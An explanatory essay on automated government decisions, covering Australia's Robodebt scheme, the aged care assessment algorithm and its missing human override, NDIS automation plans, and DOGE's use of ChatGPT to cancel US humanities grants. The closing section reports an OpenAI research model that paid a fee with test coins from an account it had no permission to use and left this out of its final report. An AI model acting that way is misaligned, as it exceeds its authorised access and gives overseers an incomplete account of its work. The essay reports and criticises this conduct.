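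Suppose Mia earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that a person earns in the fortnight. The software averages Mia's income over the whole year to get $1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit to $100. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, and Mia gets a bill for $5,850 although she owes nothing. Averaging would have done no harm to someone who earned the same amount all year, but it failed for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

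The debts were unlawful because the statute based each payment on a person's income in that fortnight, which a yearly average does not show. The government also had to prove a debt before recovering it, but under Robodebt Mia in effect had to prove that she owed nothing. Parliament had authorised the agency to recover overpayments, but not to replace the fortnightly test with a yearly one. In November 2019, after Deanna Amato sued, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for her debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement with other victims in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at $1.76 billion or more, across about 433,000 people.

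In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. His rulings cancelled the debts in those cases but did not bind the agency in others, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government could have appealed to a higher level, which would have produced a public ruling, but it chose not to. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The agency could therefore keep collecting from people who did not challenge their debts, even if it lost every case that others pursued.

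A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wanted people to have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how an automated process works. According to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*, she also wanted agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions. But she asked the government only to "consider" a consistent legal framework, and iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider one.

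Three years later the framework was still at the planning stage. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, from iTnews, reports that the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop it in July 2026. The information commissioner's office had looked at the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none published a policy on how they used the technology. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, but Mia could not have learned from such a general notice where the $5,850 came from.

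### How the assessment tool became binding

The Integrated Assessment Tool came out of a different Royal Commission, which in 2021 recommended replacing the existing aged care assessments with a single process. Suppose an 82-year-old called Joan asks for help at home. An assessor visits her and records how well she moves, remembers and copes, using some of the 11 clinical questionnaires built into the tool. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets her priority, which affects how long she waits.

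There are eight levels, worth from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, so being one level too low can cost Joan between $5,300 and $20,000. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The best way to set the scores would have been to measure how much care kept people with different needs well. The article finds no public evidence that anyone did this, and says that experts instead estimated how much support each set of answers called for. Their estimates may be good, but an assessor who disagrees with the algorithm is disagreeing with the judgment of other experts, not with a measurement.

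The department tried the tool in 2022 on actors playing older people, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, and gathered 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023. It then asked a consultancy, Taylor Fry, whether the trial data were fit for use. The consultants mainly considered a system that would work alongside human funding decisions, and thought it prudent to run one for a period before it affected funding directly, according to their review in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Their remit did not cover whether it could replace a human decision-maker. They also noticed that assessors had hardly used the memory and reasoning tests in the first half of the trial. Critics now suspect that the algorithm underestimates cognitive needs. The missing tests are a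 possible cause, although nobody has shown a connection.

The Medical Republic reports that officials told a Senate hearing the override had been removed in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Many people in the sector learned of this much later, through what The Weekly SOURCE (2026) calls a last-minute change to the rules. Just before the new system began, the department issued a manual that kept the override for residential care and some short-term programmes. In it, the department told assessors not to use the override to move anyone from one level of ongoing home support to another.

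### Reading the complaints

Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and were assigned a lower level of support. One family told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, that their mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the case, rightly adds that one family's experience does not measure how the system performs.

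A Senate inquiry heard that 834 people had requested an internal review since November. Garbutt-Young's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* reports that the total had passed 1,000 by June 2026. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if it kept up that pace, fewer than 1 per cent of the people assessed had asked for a review. The low rate doesn't show that the other results were right. Joan may not know that she can challenge her level, and she would struggle to dispute a score when nobody has told her how the algorithm calculated it.

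The results of the reviews are also ambiguous. When officials appeared before the Senate in April, they had finished 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13 per cent. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives later figures, with 132 decisions changed and 92 upheld. Another 215 people had withdrawn, and 102 requests came from people with no standing to make them. The department had therefore changed 24 per cent of the 541 cases it closed, or 59 per cent of those it decided. The second percentage is the better guide to what happens when a reviewer examines a case. Neither gives the error rate among people who never asked for a review.

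Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The manager of a Queensland provider, Flexi Care, wrote that 37 per cent of its requests for a higher level now failed and led to a recommendation for a lower one, while almost none had failed before November 2025. But providers earn more from clients with higher levels, and the earlier system may have been too generous if it approved nearly every request.

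### The same rules for everyone

The government says the previous system misallocated more than $4 billion, and that money for aged care is limited, so a dollar spent on someone who needs less help is not available to someone who needs more. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026) that the same rules have to apply equally to everyone. He also denies that artificial intelligence decides anyone's support. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* supports him on this point, since it describes the algorithm as rules-based.

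Consistency helps people who are bad at pleading their case. If one assessor is generous and another strict, what Joan gets depends partly on who assesses her. But the algorithm makes only the calculation consistent. Rae himself distinguishes the "subjective" collection of clinical data from the "objective" application of the rules, and two assessors can still record Joan's memory differently. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong might even go back and enter slightly worse answers until the level rises. That would override the algorithm without leaving a record, and only assessors willing to bend the rules would do it.

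Rae also points out that a human delegate signs off each classification. Under the Aged Care Act, the delegate must follow the method in the minister's rules and cannot withhold her signature when the result is wrong. She is formally responsible for the level but has no power to correct it, so her signature is not a safeguard against error.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026 and concluded in his report, published on 26 October, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automation, one covering explanation and review and the other independent auditing. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October,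 but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he also wrote that the department had created legal rules without understanding important parts of them, and might still not understand them. In his view, a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. This is a stronger criticism than a poor opinion poll because he was saying that people have good reason to distrust the system.

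The department cited its trials and the 200,000 assessments in its defence. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. His findings are about law, explanation and supervision, so the algorithm could still be more accurate than the assessors. The government has promised an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027, which could settle whether this is so if the reviewers compare the algorithms' results with the care people turn out to need.

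The Senate had already passed a bill on 2 July to let assessors override the algorithm. The opposition, the Greens and an independent senator, David Pocock, brought the bill, and Labor, the governing party, voted against it. It still needed the lower house's approval. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that Rae promised a new review process of the government's own at about the time of the Senate vote. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee again recommended in late November that clinicians be able to override the algorithms.

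### Discretion by computer in the disability scheme

While the Senate was trying to restore human judgment in aged care, the government was proposing to let computers make decisions in disability care. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 774,000 Australians. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth of the scheme's cost. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) reports that the budget projects $37.8 billion less growth in spending over four years. The health minister expects the number of participants to fall to about 600,000 by the end of the decade.

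The bill would also allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. Suppose Tom asks the scheme to pay for a second physiotherapy session each week. Under the law, the scheme must decide whether the support is reasonable and necessary. Unlike the question of whether Carmen's income in Spain is below a limit, this can't be settled by calculation until someone has decided how much a small improvement in Tom's walking is worth.

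The odd phrase about a state of mind probably has a legal purpose. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A statute that lets a computer's output stand in for that process would make automated decisions easier to defend in court.

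The case for automation rests largely on consistency and scale. In 2023, an independent review of the NDIS recommended that the scheme assess people's needs more consistently and base budgets on those assessments. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by a committee of the Australian Senate, lists efficiency and accuracy among the other possible benefits. If two planners read "reasonable and necessary" differently, Tom may get his second session while a neighbour with the same condition does not. A program would give them both the same answer, probably sooner than a planner would.

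Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgment, in an area where people's most basic rights are at stake. He wants much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, but says the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. His objection applies even if the program is as accurate as a planner, because it will still sometimes be wrong about Tom, and Tom would have less chance of getting the mistake corrected.

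### Whether parliament's permission is enough

An express statutory power would fix the fault that made Robodebt unlawful, because officials would no longer be changing the law on their own. It would also satisfy much of the democratic account of legitimacy, in which elected lawmakers decide what a program may do and leave the details to specialists. Voters who dislike the result would know which lawmakers to vote out.

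When parliament tells an official to fund what is reasonable and necessary, it leaves the answer open so that someone can consider Tom's circumstances. A program needs a rule or a trained model before Tom applies, so its designers decide in advance how much his circumstances will count. This moves the discretion from the planner to the designers. If parliament permits this without seeing the criteria, it has approved the use of a computer but not the policy the computer will apply.

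Parliament never sees how planners will use their discretion, but a planner has to apply her judgment to the person in front of her, and courts normally forbid officials to follow a policy so rigidly that they never consider an exception. A program applies one policy to everybody until someone changes it. This makes it much more like a general rule, which in Australia ministers usually have to lay before parliament, where either house can veto it. Automated discretion therefore needs express permission, and lawmakers must also be able to examine the criteria and reject them.

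The aged care tool comes fairly close to this model on paper. The Act requires delegates to follow the rules, and the rules prescribe the method. Yet the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. A senator could not have worked out whether Joan's condition would put her on level 3 or level 5, so the chance to veto the rules was a weaker check than it appeared.

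### Giving assessors the last word

Even published criteria will not fit everyone. Suppose Joan has motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement. On the day of the assessment she can still walk to the bathroom, but the assessor knows that she may need two people to lift her within months. If the tool gives too little weight to the speed of her decline, an assessor with discretion can correct the mistake that day, whereas a change to the algorithm might come too late for Joan, even if it helps people assessed after her.

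Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan's School of Information, gives reasons to doubt that this will work reliably. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software, and found that the evidence does not support this reliance. People tend to accept a computer's wrong answers, and they also overrule correct ones. In an earlier experiment, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen showed volunteers a risk score and asked them to predict how criminal defendants would behave. The volunteers' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge the accuracy of either. Green worries that a nominal human check makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to front-line staff.

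His evidence transfers only partly to aged care. The volunteers had no training and knew little about the defendants beyond a short description, whereas an assessor has been in Joan's house and may have seen things the form doesn't cover. The assessor's override is most likely to help when she knows something that isn't in the algorithm's data. If she only weighs the same answers differently, there is less reason to expect her to do better than the algorithm.

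Suppose the tool gets 100 of every 1,000 funding levels wrong, and assessors with an override correct half of those. If they also wrongly change 5 per cent of the 900 correct results, they create 45 new errors, and the total number of errors falls only from 100 to 95. If they wrongly change 10 per cent, the total rises to 140. Nobody knows the real figures for Australia, which is a good reason to test an override on some cases before relying on it.

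An override can also treat people unequally. The economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky who received risk scores were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In aged care, an articulate daughter who knows the system might persuade an assessor to raise her mother's level, while Joan, who lives alone and says she is managing, stays at the same level. In Australia, the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Giving assessors the last word would make those checks more important.

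The proposals in Australia differ in who would have the power and when they could use it:

| Proposal | Who could change the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The assessor | The tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority |
| Ombudsman | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests |
| Government, from January 2027 | The department, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances |

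The Senate bill protects people like Joan from a cut by an unsympathetic assessor, because assessors can override the tool only to give more. But nobody corrects the tool when it gives too much, and with a fixed budget this leaves less for people still waiting. The government's route keeps decisions more uniform, but an assessor who sees a clear mistake must send it to the department responsible for the algorithm. The Ombudsman doubted that this would be enough. His proposal lets someone close to the case act on the mistake, and would be safer if the delegate had to write down her reasons.

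The reviewer needs the power to replace the result, not just check the data entry. She also needs Joan's answers, the rule that turned them into a level, and enough time and clinical knowledge to disagree. Time will be scarce, since about 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. Joan should not have to request a review before anyone checks her result, because the people least able to complain may include those with the worst results. The department could have reviewers examine a random sample of cases as well as disputed ones, and publish how often they raise or lower a level, for whom, and in which assessment organisation.

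Those records would also show when the algorithm itself needs correcting, not just individual cases. If reviewers keep raising the level assigned to people with motor neurone disease, the department should change the algorithm and reopen the earlier cases. Someone outside the department should have the power to order that change, because under Robodebt the agency had Carney's rulings in 2017 but kept averaging incomes for two more years.

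## US humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In April 2025, two men used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help cancel more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and exhibitions. The grants were worth over $100 million. Congress had not told the men to use ChatGPT, whereas an act of parliament requires Australian officials to follow the aged care algorithm. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May that the cancellations were unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* uses emails and sworn testimony to reconstruct how they happened.

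### Awarding a grant and cancelling one

Congress created the NEH in 1965. Panels of experts assess each application, and the agency's staff add a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, which includes 26 private citizens appointed by the president, then reviews the application. The NEH's chair, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, normally cannot decide until the council has given its advice. Chairs have followed that advice more than 90 per cent of the time. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and in the cases he remembered, the recipients had broken the terms of the grant.

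In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad label for efforts to include groups that institutions have often shut out. NEH staff rated the DEI connection of each grant awarded since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had set up by executive order. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged a humanities project.

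Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and listed the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Then, for each grant that the NEH's staff had marked "not applicable", he gave ChatGPT the short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He copied the answers into his own spreadsheet as "DEI rationales", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the list to the acting chair, Michael McDonald, without telling him that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

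McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent the cancellation letters from an email address outside the agency, with a signature that McDonald had not typed. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archives such as George Washington's papers.

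| | Awarding a grant | Cancelling it |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The full application | A short description in a spreadsheet |
| Who assessed it | Expert panels, NEH staff and the council | NEH staff, two DOGE employees and ChatGPT |
| What they asked | Is this valuable work in the humanities? | Does it relate to DEI, or date from the Biden years? |
| Who decided | The chair, after receiving the council's advice | Fox and Cavanaugh, despite the chair's objections |

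McMahon acknowledges that the law does not require a second peer review before the agency ends a grant. But the law makes penalties depend on whether the chair finds that a particular recipient has substantially failed to do what the grant was for. Fox and Cavanaugh made no such findings and never opened an application while dealing with nearly 1,500 grants in three weeks.

According to the cancellation letters, the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and broke the terms of the grant agreement, and the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The letters did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT. A historian could not have saved her grant by proving that she had kept to every term of the agreement, because nobody had actually cancelled it over a breach.

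The real reasons came out because scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and individual recipients sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to produce the missing material, it handed over about 3,700 more. According to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), these records and the depositions detail DOGE's part in the cancellations.

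### A misclassified history of plastics

One grant supported *How the City Became Plastic*, a study of how plastic products spread through American buildings and infrastructure between 1950 and 1980. The project described a coalition of plastics companies that worked in many cities to persuade, pester or force officials to rewrite building codes and waste programmes in its favour. It drew on evidence from New York, Los Angeles, Cleveland and Pittsburgh.

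ChatGPT answered yes. In its rationale, it wrote that the project showed how the industry had influenced city officials to favour plastics, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, and it ended with the tag "#DEI". The rationale summarises the project fairly but gives no reason for the answer. It does not mention race, sex, religion or any disadvantaged group.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted a yes. Nobody tested this, and ChatGPT did answer no to some projects. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the result, because a great many history projects relate "at all" to something as broad as DEI, especially if nobody has defined it. Fox also asked for the verdict first, so ChatGPT wrote each explanation to fit an answer it had already given.

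The judge's other examples include a museum pavilion for a whale skeleton and old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. She chose striking cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT was wrong, and calculating an error rate would first require a definition of DEI.

More accurate answers would not have made the cancellations lawful. Fox thought ChatGPT was right about a documentary on Jewish women whom the Nazis forced into slave labour, because the documentary was about "marginalized female voices". McMahon held that the government could not cancel its grant for that reason either.

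### What the court decided

The court held that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants, because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chair and not to DOGE. In another case, the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory, in order to keep its records outside freedom of information law. McMahon cited this claim against the government, since a body that only gives advice cannot overrule the head of an agency. The government replied that McDonald had made the final decision, and McDonald agreed. But he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and he had written in an email that the decision was DOGE's.

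McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment. When the government funds private people to express their own ideas, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their views, though it may choose its own message and Congress may decline to fund an activity. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because it connected them with DEI. Its cancellation lists included roughly 420 others, which McMahon found it had targeted because the Biden administration had awarded them. She treated this as a penalty for political association.

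The part about DEI is debatable, because anyone who funds the humanities must prefer some subjects to others, and the history of a massacre is more a subject than a viewpoint. McMahon accepts that a new administration may favour different projects in future. But she answers that DOGE withdrew grants already awarded, and did so because it believed they expressed ideas the administration opposed, whether or not they did.

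Finally, she held that DOGE had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment. Courts demand an exceptionally strong justification when the government sorts people by race. ChatGPT classed a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI because the series recognised their contributions, but not a project for veterans and others in West Texas, because it "focuses on veterans". Fox said a film about the killing of Black Americans in the Colfax massacre counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

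The government would still have to explain why the race of the people a project was about made the project less deserving, even if, as a critic could object, DOGE was sorting projects by subject and the scholars who lost money could have been of any race. The objection helps the government only a little, on the ground that equal protection belongs to people rather than topics.

Most of the ruling would stand even if nobody had used AI:

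| Ground | Main evidence | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | DOGE chose the grants and sent the letters | Unchanged |
| Penalty for views on DEI | Staff ratings, ChatGPT's answers and DOGE's public statements | Would stand, perhaps for fewer grants |
| Penalty for political association | A list titled "Biden Grants" and the aim of a "clean slate" | Unchanged |
| Unequal treatment | Fox's search terms and testimony, and ChatGPT's rationales | Would probably stand, on less evidence |

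If Fox had read every application himself and written a thoughtful page on each, he would still have had no authority to cancel them.

The court left open whether an official with authority may rely on ChatGPT to cancel grants this way. If McDonald had typed the question into ChatGPT himself, the objection about DOGE's authority would not have applied, though McMahon doubted that even a chair may revoke grants wholesale over ideology. The plaintiffs had also made the usual complaint against careless administration, that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one. McMahon did not decide that claim because two recent Supreme Court orders made it doubtful that her court could hear it, and the Authors Guild and the individual recipients reserved it for an appeal.

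### Who answers for ChatGPT's answers

The government said that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon understood the government to be suggesting that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the program, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not point to any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the government's excuse to a lawyer filing a brief full of invented cases and blaming the software.

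In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more serious version of this problem, which he called the responsibility gap. We usually hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. If a machine learns its own way of deciding, its user and its maker may be unable to foresee or control what it does, and it makes no sense to blame or punish the machine. Someone may then suffer a serious wrong for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

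Most of the confusion over who was responsible for cancelling the humanities grants had nothing to do with machine learning. It arose because DOGE put McDonald's name on a decision that two other men had made. His name was on the letters, but he had not written them. NEH staff told recipients that DOGE was responsible, while the government told the court that McDonald was. The use of ChatGPT added to the confusion, because Fox had relied on it but OpenAI had not written his question.

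The reply that people must answer for the tools they choose is convincing here, because Fox could easily have foreseen and prevented the mistakes, which makes ignorance a poor excuse. A thousand answers of 120 characters come to about 20,000 words, which he could have read in two hours. He would have come across the mention of the plastics industry and could have asked what it had to do with diversity. He could also have told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI.

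Using ChatGPT made the officials easier to hold to account because it produced a written reason for each grant. McMahon quoted several of these reasons as evidence that DOGE had sorted projects by race, religion and sex. An official who rejected the same projects on instinct might have left no such record. The officials also used the messaging app Signal, and some of those messages were automatically deleted before the plaintiffs could see them.

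The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so the ruling requires the government to undo what they did but doesn't make anyone pay personally. Both men had to explain themselves under oath. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he regretted that people might have lost income they needed. He said no, because it was more important to cut the federal deficit from $2 trillion to nearly zero. A saving of $100 million is 0.005 per cent of $2 trillion.

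Responsibility is harder to assign when one person chooses the tool and another has to use it. The Australian official who signs Joan's care assessment cannot change the result, and the people who chose the algorithm have never met her. A court can still treat the result as the department's own, so somebody has a duty to correct it, but it is much less clear who deserves the blame.

Even a careful user would miss some faults. An agency might write a clear definition of the projects it wants, test a program on 500 old applications and have experts check the results. Months later, the supplier might update the program, which then starts to reject projects on Native American languages. The agency should restore those grants, just as a delivery company pays for an accident that one of its drivers causes. But it has behaved far better than Fox did, and punishing it the same way would give other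 agencies little reason to test their programs.

American discrimination law creates a further difficulty, because people harmed by a policy that doesn't openly sort by race generally have to show that officials meant to discriminate. ChatGPT's rationales named the groups involved, and Fox agreed with those rationales in his testimony. If the program had only given each project a score from 1 to 100, the judge would have had much less evidence. The scores might have been just as unfair, but software has no intentions for a court to discover, and its users might not have meant to discriminate. The reply is hardest to apply when a system does something nobody asked it to do, as some AI agents have.

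### Congress and the president

Voters had elected both sides of the underlying dispute. Congress wrote the 1965 law and appropriated the money. It told the NEH to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that had traditionally been underrepresented. Sixty years later, an elected president told agencies to stop paying for DEI. The government argued in court that pursuing the goals of "a democratically elected political branch" was a legitimate reason to end the grants.

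This argument is stronger than the plastics grant makes it look. Nobody elects peer reviewers or members of the council, and voters would gain little from electing a president who could not change what agencies fund. The government quoted Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote in 1983 that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for an agency to reassess its programmes. But as McMahon pointed out, the government left out Rehnquist's condition that the agency must stay "within the bounds established by Congress".

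McMahon relied on a 1952 Supreme Court decision against President Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger national defence. The court held that neither Congress nor the constitution had given him that power. She reasoned that if a president could not take over steel mills in wartime without authority, he could not replace Congress's policy on the humanities with his own.

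This rule can be defended on democratic as well as legal grounds. People who voted against the president may still have a representative in Congress who can argue for the spending they want. The president can veto a spending bill, but Congress can override him with a two-thirds majority. If he could cancel spending after it became law, he would have a second veto with no vote to override it.

Trump had lawful ways to change what the NEH funded. He could appoint a chair and council members who shared his views, set new priorities for future grants within the law, or ask Congress to change the law or end the funding. In May 2025 he proposed eliminating the agency in his budget, the Miami Herald reports, but by then DOGE had cancelled nearly all the grants.

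Neither Congress nor the president had formally given Fox and Cavanaugh the power to decide which grants to cancel. The president's orders told agency heads to review grants in consultation with DOGE and to cancel them where the law allowed. Fox had told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

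### What the recipients got back

In 2025 McMahon issued a temporary order that suspended the cancellations and stopped the government from committing the money elsewhere. Her ruling in May 2026 permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The government must withdraw its cancellation letters, but the order does not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

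The distinction comes from a law that sends most large claims for money under federal contracts to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. The government argued that the whole dispute belonged there, but McMahon kept the case because the plaintiffs were asking her to declare the cancellations unlawful, which the specialist court has no general power to do. If the government still refuses to pay, recipients may have to sue again. Her power to hear the case may be the part of the ruling most open to challenge, since the Supreme Court's two emergency orders in 2025 largely favoured the government in disputes over education and medical research grants. She said those orders did not settle this case because they concerned ordinary administrative law, while her ruling rests on the constitution and on DOGE's complete lack of authority.

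*A Federal Judge Ruled the NEH Grant Terminations Unconstitutional* (Cummings, 2026) reported that the cancelled grant money had still not been paid two weeks after the ruling. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer, had received $50,000 of his $60,000 grant before DOGE cancelled it. The ruling struck down the cancellation but did not order the government to pay him the remaining $10,000.

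Late payment would not repair the damage the delay did to some recipients. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor in Pennsylvania, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. The NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it, from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before that year began, and the court ruled in her favour a week after it ended.

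## AI agents that give away or spend other people's money

Two men had to copy ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet and send the letters that cancelled grants, but an AI agent can move money by itself. In 2026 one agent bungled a small gift and sent a stranger tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper. Another needed to pay a fee to finish a coding task and spent test currency from someone else's account. Neither agent was trying to redistribute wealth, but both cases show how an agent can give or take without permission. Some philosophers' arguments imply that an agent in charge of a rich person's money should deliberately give it away without permission to save lives.

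### A small gift that went wrong

In February 2026 Nik Pash, who works for OpenAI, built a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde in his spare time. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency, told it to make no mistakes, and announced that the agent would try to become a millionaire. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, Pash describes looser instructions that let the agent do whatever it wanted and have fun.

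Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and put 5 per cent of the tokens in its wallet. The agent began sending small sums to people who begged from it on the social network X, usually adding an insult. Pash says the habit began after it read Georges Bataille, a French writer who argued that surplus wealth must be squandered. Pash found the gifts amusing and let them continue.

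Then a software error forced Pash to start a new session. The agent could reread its old messages, which showed it giving tokens to beggars, but it had no record of the large holding already in its wallet. A man asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent him all 52 million tokens. Pash traced the mistake to the missing record, though some commentators had suspected a misplaced decimal point.

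Estimates of the gift's value differ widely. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts it at $250,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000. Multiplying the number of tokens by the current price overstates their value, because selling so many at once pushes the price down. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

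News of the mistake attracted buyers, and trading fees raised the balance of the agent's wallet to more than $300,000. Some traders wondered whether the gift had been a publicity stunt. Pash says it was an oversight, and the later profit is not evidence that he planned it.

### Test currency from somebody else's account

On 26 June an internal OpenAI model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, according to a company report summarised in The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). The model had to publish programs on Sepolia, a network where developers practise with test coins that have no market value. Publishing costs a small fee in those coins, and OpenAI had supplied none. The company also "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently", according to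 the report, as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

The model found an account it could get into and used it to pay the fee. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning, in which it questioned whether this was ethical and concluded that the coins were worthless and "effectively abandoned", and that anybody could have taken them. In its final message, the model reported that the work was done but not whose coins had paid for it. OpenAI discovered this three months later, on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring.

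Coins without a price can still be useful to their owner. According to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, the model had already tried and failed to get free ones. The account holder might have been keeping hers for a test of her own. The model also could not tell whether the account was abandoned or just badly protected, and a badly protected account still belongs to someone.

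OpenAI criticized the model for relying on its own judgment about likely harm instead of the account holder's permission. That judgment was probably correct, since the loss seems to have been trivial. But the same reasoning could justify taking real money from anyone rich enough not to suffer, if the agent thought the task important.

The model made matters worse by leaving the payment out of its final message. If it had disclosed the payment in June, OpenAI could have tried to trace the owner and replace her coins. The Free Press Journal reports that nobody has identified her and that OpenAI has withheld the amount and the account's address, so she may never learn what happened.

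### Agents that run shops and raise money

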